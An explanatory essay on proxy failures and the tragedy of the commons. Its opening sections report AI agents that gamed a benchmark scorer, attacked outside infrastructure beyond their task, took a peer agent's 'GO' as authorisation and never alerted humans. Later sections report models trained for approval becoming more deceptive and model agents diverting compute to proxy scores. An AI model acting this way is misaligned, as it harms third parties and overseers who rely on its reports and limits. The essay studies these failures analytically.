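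OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* records that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from this group. Agents with no legitimate way to succeed were therefore far more likely to look for an illegitimate one. OpenAI also found that cheating had increased during the training runs that produced the main model involved. In some cases training had rewarded the cheating, which made it more likely to happen again.

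METR examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment and found that 97 sought access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts. OpenAI calls the search for solutions a primary driver of the incident, while METR thinks that learning how the scorer worked mattered more, but on either account the agents were trying to pass the test.

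These counts are somewhat uncertain. METR had more than a thousand very long transcripts and six days on OpenAI's premises, so it relied heavily on AI agents to read them. It did not check in detail how motives were classified, and it warns that its AI analysts may have described the agents in the transcripts too charitably.

Score-seeking also doesn't explain the volunteers' willingness to sacrifice. Many of them had already seen their flag in a way that they expected the scorer to punish, so they thought they had little to lose. One agent with a large remaining budget reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero" and that the sacrifice was therefore rational. Another removed its risky experiment because it might have kept it from passing. Both were weighing their own scores. But an agent that has no chance of passing gains nothing by helping the rest, so concern for its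 own score would leave it indifferent, and something else must have led it to help.

OpenAI says that it trains its models to work together on approved tasks, and that this habit carried over to agents that were supposed to be working separately. In METR's sample, 21 of the 100 agents cited helping their peers or the group as a reason for joining.

Agents also took on goals from one another. One agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, and paused. The score had not changed when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, but the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

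Having a score to pursue was not enough on its own to produce such behaviour. OpenAI later measured how readily its models would compromise outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its public products. The models still had a score to pursue, so the instructions and software must also matter a great deal.

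Finally, the agents often recognised what they were doing. They wrote that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes that it was unethical, but this rarely stopped them. One summed up its reasons for carrying on as "task impossible, peers doing it". They were closer to Lloyd's herder, who may know whose grass the extra cattle will eat, than to a robot that may not know vases matter because its objective leaves them out.

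A few agents refused to take part, and the group sometimes restrained its members. One agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed this as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get past security. The first agent obeyed, but the attack on the company continued. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

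## Competition over a flawed measure

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no reason to compete, since one agent's pass took nothing away from another's. With many other proxies, one competitor's gain is a loss for the rest, because parents compare schools, customers compare sellers and voters compare candidates. Goodhart's Law and the tragedy of the commons can then combine. One competitor gets ahead by giving up something the measure leaves out, and the others have to do the same or fall behind.

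### Why the rest must follow

Suppose two tutoring firms share a town of 200 pupils, who each pay 1 in fees. Each firm has ten teaching hours a week to divide between drilling pupils for a test and other teaching. Parents see only the test scores, so a firm that does 60% of the town's drilling attracts 60% of the pupils. The tutors also value other teaching, so they count each hour of drilling as a loss of 10.

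If both firms drill for one hour, each has 100 pupils and a net result of 90. If one firm moves to two hours, it attracts 133 pupils and its result rises to 113. The other firm keeps only 67 pupils and drops to 57, so it has a reason to drill more too. They reach equilibrium at five hours each. Each firm has 100 pupils again, but its result has fallen to 50. If only one firm went back to one hour, it would keep 33 pupils and its result would drop to 23.

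More rivals make the outcome worse, even if the town has 100 pupils for every firm:

| Firms | Hours of drilling per firm | Hours for everything else | Pupils per firm | Result per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 100 | 50 |
| 5 | 8 | 2 | 100 | 20 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 100 | 10 |

Both firms would gain if they both drilled less, just as the herders would all gain if they all kept fewer cattle. The pupils lose the untested teaching, as they did with the single tutor. If the firms placed no value on that teaching, both would drill for all ten hours and still have 100 pupils each. The pupils would then lose even more, but the firms would gain nothing from an agreement to drill less. The contest is therefore a tragedy of the commons for the firms only if they value the teaching they give up.

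Ranking also changes the effect of a merger. The agency that took over five tutors had no reason to cut their drilling, because each tutor's bonus depended only on their own pupils. A company that bought both of these firms would cut the drilling at once, because the firms drill only to take pupils from each other.

The blogger Scott Alexander described the general pattern in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Competitors can sometimes get more of what they are competing for by sacrificing something else they value. Those who do get ahead, and those who refuse are eliminated. Eventually everyone has about the same rank as before but is worse off, and the process continues until there is nothing left to sacrifice. Alexander named the force behind this pattern after Moloch, the god to whom parents in the Bible sacrificed their children. AI companies that cut safety testing to release models sooner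 could be another case.

Alexander also listed factors that hold the process back, including excess resources and physical limitations. A tutoring firm with a long waiting list can lose some pupils and still fill its places, and no firm can drill for more than the ten hours it has. Competition is also often weaker than the argument assumes. If half the families in the two-firm town chose the nearer firm, only 100 pupils would choose by scores, and each firm would drill for 2.5 hours instead of five.

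### What limits the decline

Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, simulated such a contest to find out what it leads to. The competitors differ in talent, and each has a "practice", a way of working learned mostly from others. In each round, they first decide how hard to work, given their current rank on the proxy. Some of the losers then drop out at random, and newcomers who have learned the winners' practices, with small variations, replace them. When competition is set at 0.9, only the top 10% are safe from dropping out.

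In this simulation, a practice can spread without anyone deciding to cheat, simply because the laboratories that use it survive. A laboratory that runs small studies out of habit may publish more papers, grow faster and train more students, who then take the habit elsewhere. Lloyd's herder, by contrast, worked out what an extra animal would bring in.

Braganza represents the quality of the proxy as the angle between the direction that raises the proxy fastest and the direction that raises the goal fastest. The cosine of this angle gives the effect on the goal of each unit of work aimed entirely at the proxy. At 60 degrees, each unit adds 0.5 to the goal, at 90 degrees it adds nothing, and at 120 degrees it subtracts 0.5.

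In the 60-degree case, people who aim at the goal add 1 to it for each unit of effort but only 0.5 to the proxy, so they lose to people who aim at the proxy. Once everyone aims at the proxy, each unit of effort adds only 0.5 to the goal. If competition also doubles their effort, the total added to the goal stays the same. At 120 degrees, aiming at the proxy harms the goal, so extra effort would do more damage. Stronger competition does not always increase effort, and in the simulation people worked hardest when competition was moderate.

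The simulated systems tended to settle at a fairly stable level of corruption, despite the word "inevitable" in the title. That level depended on how much information the proxy gave about the goal and how strongly people wanted to do their jobs well for the sake of the work itself. In the two-firm town, the tutors' concern for untested teaching similarly limits drilling. If they counted each hour of drilling as a loss of 20 instead of 10, they would drill for 2.5 hours instead of 5.

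This protection covers only the harm that people know about. Braganza includes in the goal only the parts that competitors can privately see. He also leaves out costs unrelated to both the goal and the proxy, such as lost leisure. A conscientious tutor may refuse to crowd out reading, but cannot protect something that nobody has noticed.

It is also hard to check how far a real system has declined, because whatever is easiest to measure usually ends up in the proxy. Much of the evidence comes from interviews and surveys instead. Braganza suggests using measures that matter little in the competition, such as whether other scientists can reproduce a result, but these would stay informative only as long as nobody's career depended on them.

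### Training models to win an audience

Braganza listed politics among the suspected cases, with votes as the proxy and populism as the corruption. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested something similar with two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories.

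A model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou trained the model to write more like the majority's choice. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people would say about each version. The trained model then competed against the original model on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories, while GPT-4o checked both models' texts for deception and other harmful content.

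The table gives the results for text feedback. A gain of 5.9 points means the trained model won 55.9% of its contests against the original. Deception means misrepresenting the product in the sales task and spreading disinformation in the other two.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Deceptive texts before | Deceptive texts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
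| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news article gave the toll as at least 78. Populist rhetoric also increased in the campaign statements, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. In the sixth case, Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate.

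Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. In the sales task, Llama's increase amounts to about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. El and Zou's summary makes the trade-off look clearer than it was, because it pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing from a different training method. In the run with the 6.3-point gain, misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%, which is less than the variation between repeated checks of the same texts. The summary's election figures also combine results from two models.

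El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and education instead of life story. The trained models won at least as often on average. Misrepresentation rose by an average of 18% and populism by 19%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The effects on sales pitches and populism are therefore more convincing than the rest.

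The gains appeared with real people as well as the simulated audience. People preferred the trained Llama's product description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. But they never received the products, so they couldn't check the claims against them, and El and Zou note that real customers may punish invented details.

The experiment is stronger evidence about optimising for approval than about rivalry. Both versions of each text came from the same model, and no second firm trained a model in response. When only one of two social media accounts uses the trained Qwen, it wins 57.5% of the contests. If both used it, each would win half, as when neither did, but 4.8% of their posts would contain disinformation instead of 1.7%, and readers would bear most of the harm.

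### Papers and moderators

Science is a current example of people competing on a flawed measure while drawing on a shared resource. Employers and funders often judge researchers partly by how many papers they have written, which makes the number of papers a proxy for their contribution to knowledge. Many researchers post their papers on arXiv, a free online archive. Volunteer moderators check that each submission meets arXiv's standards, and the time they spend on one paper is not available for others.

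On 1 October 2026 the archive introduced a cap on submissions. A researcher may now submit two papers per calendar month and have at most three under consideration at once (Gault, 2026). *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) called the cap a "stopgap" while the archive improves its moderation tools and decides what to expect of authors who use AI. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) gives the submission figure for the first month under the cap.

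| Month | Submissions |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026 (with the cap) | 42,152 |

Goodhart's law explains why a researcher might write more papers than the research needs. Splitting one study into three papers triples the count without adding to knowledge. According to Gault, the archive has received more of these "salami papers", more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more dense papers written by AI.

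The tragedy of the commons explains why those papers harm other people. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the archive's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time. So other authors' papers can wait days or weeks. An author who submits a thin paper gets all the credit for it, but everyone in the queue shares the delay.

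The archive had been free and open for decades without these problems becoming so severe. Boboris explains that people could once write papers only up to a practical speed limit, so moderators had to restrain only the few who far exceeded it. War, poaching and disease similarly kept the herds small on Hardin's pasture. AI tools have removed the limit on writing, but the moderators are still volunteers with no more time than before.

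Either problem could exist without the other. If every author had a private moderator, sliced papers would still mislead hiring committees but would not delay anyone. If nobody counted papers, moderators could still be overwhelmed, because AI also helps people do more real research. Avasthi (2026) objects to the cap for this reason, arguing that it ties the amount of science on record to volunteers' available time. The shortage of moderators' time is well documented, since September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, but the submission figures do not measure how many authors were trying to lengthen their publication lists.

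Submissions rose by 4.4% in the first month of the cap, compared with an average of about 2.8% a month over the previous two years. That is a poor start, but one month is little evidence, and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the cap. The cap also limits each submitter, not the total number of submissions. According to the astrophysics blog telescoper (2026), large collaborations will probably get around it by having different co-authors submit their papers. Five co-authors could submit ten a month. Similarly, the rules in the fishing village of Mawelle gave every net a fair turn but did not effectively limit the number of nets.

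The number of submissions is only a proxy for the burden on moderators. If the cap kept out a few people who each sent dozens of poor papers, the queue might move faster even though total submissions rose. The number of support tickets in October, or the average wait, would be a better test.

### A shared risk from diverted work

Sometimes the shared damage also makes the proxy more attractive. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), by Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models an economy where this happens. A busy queue, by contrast, delays papers but does not give authors a reason to write worse ones.

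Many small firms each give an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent uses some of it for the firm's work and diverts an amount b to an unauthorised task that raises a proxy score. For example, it may find ways to pass performance tests without writing the software the firm wanted. The agent cares about both profit and the score, and chooses b to maximise

m × profit + ψ log(1 + b/b₀).

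Here ψ is the weight the agent gives to the score, b₀ controls how quickly the benefit of further diversion fades, and m is the share of profit that the firm expects to keep. The agent diverts capacity until

m × marginal profit = ψ / (b₀ + b),

where marginal profit is what one more unit of useful capacity would earn.

The share m can fall below 1 because the firms face a common risk. The more capacity the agents divert in total, the more likely a disaster is to destroy part of everyone's income. Pinter gives the Hugging Face attack as an example of diversion at one company harming another. Each agent is too small to affect the overall risk, so it ignores its own contribution, as a herder ignores most of the damage from one more cow. The firm's owner also loses useful work to the pursuit of a score, which is a proxy failure. Unlike the tutoring firms, the agents do not compete on the score,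 since one agent's success does not reduce another's.

Suppose marginal profit stays at 4, ψ is 20 and b₀ is 1. With no risk, m is 1 and the agent diverts 4 units, because 20/(1 + 4) = 4. If the firm expects to keep only 80% of its profit, m is 0.8 and useful work is worth 3.2 per unit to the agent, so it diverts 5.25 units, because 20/(1 + 5.25) = 3.2. The agent diverts more because the disaster would not reduce its score, which is now worth relatively more. The extra diversion by all the agents raises the risk again. If that lowers m to 0.7, each agent diverts about 6.1 units. Pinter calls this the aggregate-risk feedback.

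Marginal profit would actually rise above 4 as agents divert capacity. Firms would have less use for workers, so wages would fall. Cheaper labour and the scarcity of useful capacity would both make the remaining useful capacity more profitable. Pinter calls this price discipline. In the main numerical example, halving the useful capacity raises marginal profit by 74%, and 59 percentage points of that rise would occur even if wages did not change. In the simpler illustration, if marginal profit rose from 4 to 4.5 as m fell to 0.8, the agent would divert about 4.6 units instead of 5.25. Price discipline works only because the agent cares about profit as well as the score. It does not prevent the loss, since output, wages and the owners' income all fall when agents divert more.

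### Good and bad equilibria

If the feedback is strong enough, the same economy can settle in very different states. Using deliberately extreme parameters, in which a disaster destroys 99% of output, Pinter finds two equilibria. In one, agents divert about 3% of capacity and the chance of a disaster is about 14%. In the other, they divert about 87% and the chance is about 99%.

The agents, firms and technology are identical in both states. When agents expect little diversion, they expect firms to keep most of their profits, so useful work is worth doing. When they expect a lot of diversion, profits will probably be lost anyway, so agents do better by pursuing the score. A third equilibrium, at about 35% diversion, is unstable. If agents expected slightly more diversion than that, they would divert even more, and the economy would move towards 87%.

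Pinter proves that there is only one equilibrium whenever

ξ(1 − ρ)(A + b₀) / (4(1 − γ)) < 1.

A is each firm's capacity, ξ measures how quickly diversion raises the risk, ρ is the share of income that survives a disaster, and γ measures how strongly output depends on useful capacity. In the example with three equilibria, the left-hand side is about 1.7. A value above 1 allows several equilibria but does not guarantee them.

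An agent with a flawed objective may also do no harm. In the same example, if ψ is below 0.02 and nobody else diverts anything, the agent gains more from useful work than from the score, so it diverts nothing. But when ψ is between about 0.017 and 0.02, a bad equilibrium exists alongside this harmless one, so the same agent can divert most of its capacity if the others do. Above about 0.027, only the bad equilibrium remains.

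### Too much investment, or too little

So far the firms' capacity has been fixed. When owners choose how much to install, they can foresee that their own agents will divert some of it, but they take wages and the common risk as given. They miss three effects of everyone expanding together:

- Wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and leads agents to divert more.
- The risk of a disaster rises, which makes the score more attractive and increases diversion further.
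- The disaster itself becomes more likely.

All three make expansion less valuable to society than to the owner. In Pinter's example, owners install 1 unit of capacity, at which point the last bit costs 0.200 per unit but benefits society by only 0.141. Welfare would be highest at about 0.86 units, so the owners install about a sixth too much. Pinter proves that a small joint cut in capacity would raise welfare whenever agents divert some capacity and the feedback is too weak to sustain itself.

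With two industries, the opposite can happen. Suppose one makes software, the other makes devices, and people want both together. If device makers add capacity, they produce more devices, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. Software agents then find useful work more rewarding and divert less. Device makers do not count this benefit when deciding how much to invest, so they may invest too little.

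In Pinter's example of this case, the software agents divert about 61% of their capacity and the device agents 0.25%. A small expansion in software capacity raises total diversion by about 63% of the capacity added. The same expansion in devices lowers total diversion by about 2% of the capacity added and makes people better off. When Pinter varied how strongly the agents valued their scores, a small expansion in devices was beneficial in 25 of 27 cases. Total diversion fell in 14 of those 25, and in the other 11 the gain in production outweighed the added risk. The benefit depends on people not being able to replace software with devices too easily. If they can, making more devices no longer raises the price of software enough to keep the software agents working.

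Putting many firms' agents under one controller does not reliably solve the problem either. A controller with a large share of the economy has a reason to reduce the common risk, because its own firms bear much of it. But it can also see that diversion saves its firms money by lowering wages, and this incentive to divert more may be stronger or weaker than the incentive to reduce the risk.

Nobody has measured most of the quantities in this model. Pinter asked four AI models for plausible values in a hypothetical population of 10,000 software firms, three times each. Each of the 12 sets of central estimates gave a single equilibrium, in which agents diverted between 1% and 6.6% of capacity and the chance of a common loss was at most 1.3% a year. The feedback added no more than 0.13 percentage points to diversion. The low diversion is a weak finding, because the AI models had mostly been asked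 to estimate how much agents would divert without any common risk. The small feedback follows from the model, but only if the AI models' guesses about the size and likelihood of a disaster are roughly right. In two of the more pessimistic scenarios they supplied, the chance of a common loss was about 68% and 83%.

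## Remedies, and how curing one failure can cause the other

Five herders on the model pasture keep 100 animals and get 2,000 from them, although 60 animals would give 3,600. The content recommendation system finishes with a true total of 14.1 when 20 was possible. Remedies for overgrazing come mostly from economics, while many remedies for a bad proxy come from AI research. Few of these remedies work equally well on both problems.

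### Taxes, quotas and bargains

A tax can make each herder pay for the harm done to the others. With a total herd of 60, each of the five herders has 12 animals and the neighbours have 48. One more animal would lower the yield of each of those 48 by 1, so the right tax is 48 per animal. A herder with x animals then stops where

120 − X − x = 48,

and with five equal herds this gives X = 60.

The herders may still hate the tax. Each earns 720 from 12 animals and pays 576 in tax, which leaves 144, less than the 400 each made while overgrazing. The authority collects 2,880 in all. If it returns this money in equal sums fixed in advance, every herder ends up with 720.

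A quota of 12 animals each gives the same result without any payments. A sole owner would also stop at 60, and could afford to buy out the other four herders, who were earning only 1,600 between them. In Pinter's model, however, a single controller can also have reasons to do more damage. Community rules such as those of Törbel work like a quota, except that the users set and enforce the limit themselves.

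The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the people affected can sometimes settle the matter by bargaining, if their rights are clear and making a deal costs little. Suppose again that each animal costs a village 10 by fouling its stream. If a sole owner has the right to foul the stream, cutting the herd from 60 to 55 loses the owner 25 and saves the village 50, so the village could offer 35 and both would gain. If the village has a right to a clean stream, the owner must pay it 10 for each animal. The 55th animal adds 11 to the owner's income and the 56th only 9, so the owner stops at 55. The herd is therefore the same size whether the village pays the owner or the owner pays the village.

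Coase knew that deals are often hard to make. The fishing families of Guadeloupe would have had to trace the pesticide, find one another and agree on who would pay before they could bargain with the island's banana growers.

These remedies are much less help to the school whose tutor drills pupils for six hours a week. A charge of 8 per hour of drilling would bring the tutor down to the best level, two hours. But a head teacher who could count those hours, and knew how much each one harmed the pupils, would not need to rely on test scores. A charge is easier to apply on the pasture, where anyone can count the cattle. A new bargain with the tutor would also be hard to enforce, because the school cannot check whether the tutor keeps a promise to teach well.

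Ownership can help if it makes the optimiser bear the cost that the proxy leaves out. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave this as the reason fast-food chains use franchisees, who lose money themselves if they let a restaurant deteriorate. But all the franchisees share the chain's name. Suppose a chain has 100 restaurants, and one of them saves 10 by cleaning less but drives away customers worth 50, with the loss spread evenly across the chain. That franchisee gains 10 and loses 0.5. If all 100 do the same, each gains 10 and loses 50. Franchising has then replaced a proxy failure with a tragedy of the commons, so the chain still has to inspect the kitchens.

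### Widening the target or stopping early

The obvious remedy for an incomplete proxy is to add what is missing. Counting diversity as well as revenue and engagement quality raises the recommendation system's final total from 14.1 to 17.3. One more attribute has recovered 3.2 of the missing 5.9, and including well-being with the right weight would recover the rest. (This assumes, as before, that well-being cannot fall below zero.)

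On the pasture, a wider target works only if everybody adopts it. If all five herders aim for the highest total yield, they will keep 60 animals. If only one does, the other four will keep 96 animals between them, which is already too many, so the fifth does best for the group by keeping none. The total yield then rises from 2,000 to 2,304, but the four herders get 576 each and the fifth loses an income of 400.

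Stopping early is easier than finding a better measure. The recommendation system reaches its best total, 20, when its proxy score is 10. Stopping anywhere between 2 and 14 still leaves the result better than at the start, so the designers' timing need not be exact. However, the proxy score is still rising at 10, so they can't tell from it when to stop. They need to measure the true objective occasionally, perhaps through a survey too expensive to run every day. If they measured it at proxy scores of 6, 10 and 14, they would find totals of 18.8, 20 and 16, and could then go back to 10 if the changes were reversible.

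If only one herder stops early, the neighbours add enough animals to offset most of the reduction. When one of the five keeps only 12 animals, the other four increase their herds to 21.6 each (allowing fractions), and the total falls only from 100 to 98.4. The restrained herder's income drops from 400 to 259.

### Limiting what the optimiser may change

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied an optimiser that has to keep every unmeasured attribute at its starting value. If the proxy values the measured attributes as the principal would with the unmeasured ones fixed at those values, any rise in the proxy is an equal rise in the true objective (Proposition 2), so over-optimisation is impossible.

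The limit can also prevent any improvement. If the recommendation system has to keep diversity and well-being at their starting level of 7, their squares use up 98 of the 100 available, so revenue and engagement cannot both rise. The total stays at 16, which is better than 14.1 but well below 20.

Keeping every unmeasured attribute fixed would also require a list of them, which a general penalty on change avoids. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the usual form as

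reward = specified reward − λ × distance from a baseline.

The baseline is usually what would have happened if the AI system had done nothing, and λ sets how heavily changes from it are penalised. If the baseline is an empty pasture, distance is measured by the number of animals a herder keeps, and λ is 48, then the penalty equals the tax on cattle.

The choice of baseline can make the penalty backfire. Suppose a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks, and is penalised for any change from what would have happened if it had done nothing. The vase would have broken, so an unbroken vase counts as a change. After collecting the reward, the robot can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt to break.

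Designers can prevent this by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on, instead of with doing nothing from the start. But suppose a robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The robot receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't cancel the penalty, so the robot has no reason to close it. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no baseline that encouraged useful tidying up without also encouraging robots to undo their own work.

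Limiting each optimiser also does little to protect a commons that many optimisers share. If a rule ignores impacts as small as one animal, 100 herders can add one each and crowd the pasture as much as five unrestrained herders did.

### Revising the target

A principal can also keep changing the target. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version, the principal checks the state of the world at regular intervals and either gives the optimiser a new proxy, keeps the old one or switches the optimiser off.

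Without further assumptions, the best the principal can guarantee is zero gain, by switching the optimiser off immediately (Proposition 3). An optimiser left running might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny increase in revenue before the next check. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient optimiser, which gives up unmeasured attributes only when it needs the resources to raise measured ones.

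The principal should then choose the attributes with the highest "sensitivity", which is how much the true objective rises per extra unit of resource spent on an attribute. In the recommendation system, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), which at the start is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being. A proxy made of the most sensitive attributes is guaranteed to improve the true objective within some distance of the starting point (Theorem 3). The principal can repeat this step by step, as long as the optimiser does not move too far between checks (Proposition 4).

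This method guarantees improvement but may stall before the best state. To reach the best state, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine revision with limited impact. In each round, the proxy contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the optimiser has to leave the others alone (Proposition 5). If each round runs until the proxy stops rising, two rounds are enough for the recommendation system:

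| Round | Attributes in the proxy | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| 1 | Revenue, diversity | 5 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| 2 | Engagement quality, well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The proxy never includes more than two attributes, yet the system reaches 20. But the principal has to see all four attributes and judge which matters most at the moment. Here that means noticing when well-being has become more or less important than diversity, which may still be easier than scoring well-being exactly every day. The optimiser must also let the principal change its target.

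Frequent checks take somebody's time, which can become a shared resource. If ten departments share one inspector and each expands its work without accounting for the inspector's time, all of them are checked less often. Each department's target can then do harm for longer before anyone revises it.

On a commons, revising a shared limit can help a great deal. A good fishing quota, for example, has to change with the size of the stock, because a catch that a healthy stock can sustain will run down a depleted one. Revising each user's goal does not help, because users already want what is good for them individually.

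### When the limit becomes a target

Taxes and quotas both need a measure of the damage, and people who want to pay less or take more have a reason to manipulate it. Suppose the authority allows each of the five herders 12 animals, and they all switch to a larger breed that eats and yields 50% more. The official herd is still 60, but the pasture now carries the equivalent of 90 ordinary animals. The total yield is 90 × 30 = 2,700, or three-quarters of what the authority expected.

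Fishing quotas have a similar weakness. Governments often limit the tonnage a boat may land, because officials can weigh fish in a harbour much more easily than they can watch a net at sea. The weight landed is a proxy for the weight killed. Crews can reduce the weight they land by throwing fish overboard, but many of those fish die.

Suppose a boat is allowed to land 100 tonnes of cod. Half of its catch by weight is large fish worth €4 a kilo, and the other half is small fish worth €2. If it lands everything it catches, it earns €300,000. If it catches 200 tonnes and throws back all the small fish, it lands 100 tonnes of large ones and earns €400,000. Throwing back the small fish is more profitable as long as the extra fishing costs less than €100,000. The harbour records show 100 tonnes either way, but if the discarded fish die, the second method kills twice as much cod.

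Crews also discard fish when one net catches several species. A boat that has used up its cod quota but not its haddock quota can keep fishing for haddock and throw the cod back. Between 2015 and 2019 the European Union phased in a requirement to land catches of species under quota, with some exemptions. This brings the landed catch closer to the amount of fish killed, which the quota is meant to limit, but somebody has to monitor boats at sea. It can also increase the incentive to cheat, since an honest crew may have to stop fishing for haddock once its cod quota runs out.

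### Paying factories to destroy a gas

The most expensive known failures of this kind involved the atmosphere, which is a commons because each country gets the full benefit of its emissions but shares the warming with everyone. In the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, industrialised countries agreed to limit their emissions. The treaty's Clean Development Mechanism let them meet part of their targets by buying credits from projects in developing countries. Each credit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, that a project had kept out of the air.

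Some of these projects were at factories that made the refrigerant HCFC-22. Making it also produces a waste gas, HFC-23, which factories usually released. The treaty's rules counted a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a factory that burned one tonne earned 11,700 credits. *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a request by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch to change the rules, estimated the running cost of burning the gas at less than 10 cents per credit. At $10 a credit, a factory could earn $117,000 for each tonne it burned, at a running cost of less than $1,200. Under some assumptions, the credits were worth four to five times what it cost to make the refrigerant.

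A factory could now profit from making more waste. Suppose it makes 1,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year and could keep its waste to 1% of this, or 10 tonnes. If it lets the waste rise to 3% and burns all 30 tonnes, it earns 351,000 credits instead of 117,000. The harm comes from the extra 234,000 credits, not from the extra 20 tonnes of waste, which the factory burns. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) explains that a country that buys such credits can use them instead of cutting its own emissions.

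Officials saw this danger early. UNFCCC's *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"*, written in 2010 by a panel of the UN climate convention, describes two caps the rules placed on each factory. Refrigerant counted towards credits only up to the factory's highest yearly output between 2000 and 2004. The waste ratio could not exceed 3% or the factory's lowest yearly ratio in that period, whichever was smaller.

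Many factories then treated the caps as targets. The panel found that twelve stopped production when they reached the output cap. Carbon Market Watch describes one that made 15 to 20 tonnes a day until it reached the cap, then slowed down or shut, and started again on the first day of the next crediting year. Most factories also kept their waste ratio at or just above the cap, although their ratios had varied much more before the scheme.

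Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it, and that the scheme's rules seemed to be the main influence on how much refrigerant they made. One Chinese factory had reported yearly waste ratios of 1.64% to 1.87% before the scheme, but its ratio fell to 1.1% during a period when it could not earn credits. Only two of the 162 monitoring reports covered a period entirely without credits, so the comparison between periods with and without credits rests on little data, but the factories' stops and restarts at the output cap also suggest that the rules influenced production.

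By June 2010 these projects had earned 52% of all credits issued under the mechanism. The mechanism's executive board suspended the crediting method that year, according to Carbon Market Watch (2011).

### What happened without the caps

Three projects at two Russian chemical sites, covering four production lines, provided something close to a test of what the caps had achieved. They earned credits for burning HFC-23 and another waste gas, SF6, under Joint Implementation, a similar scheme for projects in industrialised countries. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) reports that two of the projects originally used the same kind of caps, but dropped them in June 2011 and backdated the change to January 2010. The third project never had caps.

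From the second quarter of 2011, waste at the first two projects rose abruptly to unprecedented levels, mostly because the plants generated more waste per unit of product. According to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*, waste SF6 at one plant reached 16.9% of useful output, up from 2% before the plant could earn credits. Across the four lines, excess credits totalled 28–33 million, or 66–79% of those issued for the periods without caps.

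Joint Implementation was supposed to have another safeguard. For every credit a host country issued, it had to cancel one of its own emission allowances, so it would bear the loss if it issued too many. But Russia had far more allowances than it needed, because its industry had shrunk after the Soviet Union collapsed. It could therefore issue excess credits at no loss to itself, and the harm fell on everyone who shares the atmosphere.

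The Chinese factories could easily aim for their caps, but the Russian figures suggest that the caps had also prevented a lot of waste. Carbon Market Watch wanted to cap the credited waste ratio much lower, at 0.2%. Every factory's ratio was far above that, so making more waste would earn nothing extra. The group calculated that a factory that already had an incinerator would still make money by burning the gas at $1 per credit.

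Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a reply to Schneider, argued that better caps would not fix the underlying problem, which was that the board could not credibly refuse credits once a factory was running. Suppose a company can earn 10 from a business that emits 5 tonnes, or 5 from a plant that emits 100. An incinerator would cost 3 and cut the plant's emissions to 10, and credits for the 90 tonnes avoided would sell for 18. With credits the plant earns 5 + 18 − 3 = 20, so the company builds the plant if it expects to receive credits. Once the plant is running, the board has to choose between emissions of 10 tonnes with credits and 100 without, so it issues the credits. The company ends up emitting 10 tonnes, whereas without the scheme it would have chosen the other business and emitted 5.

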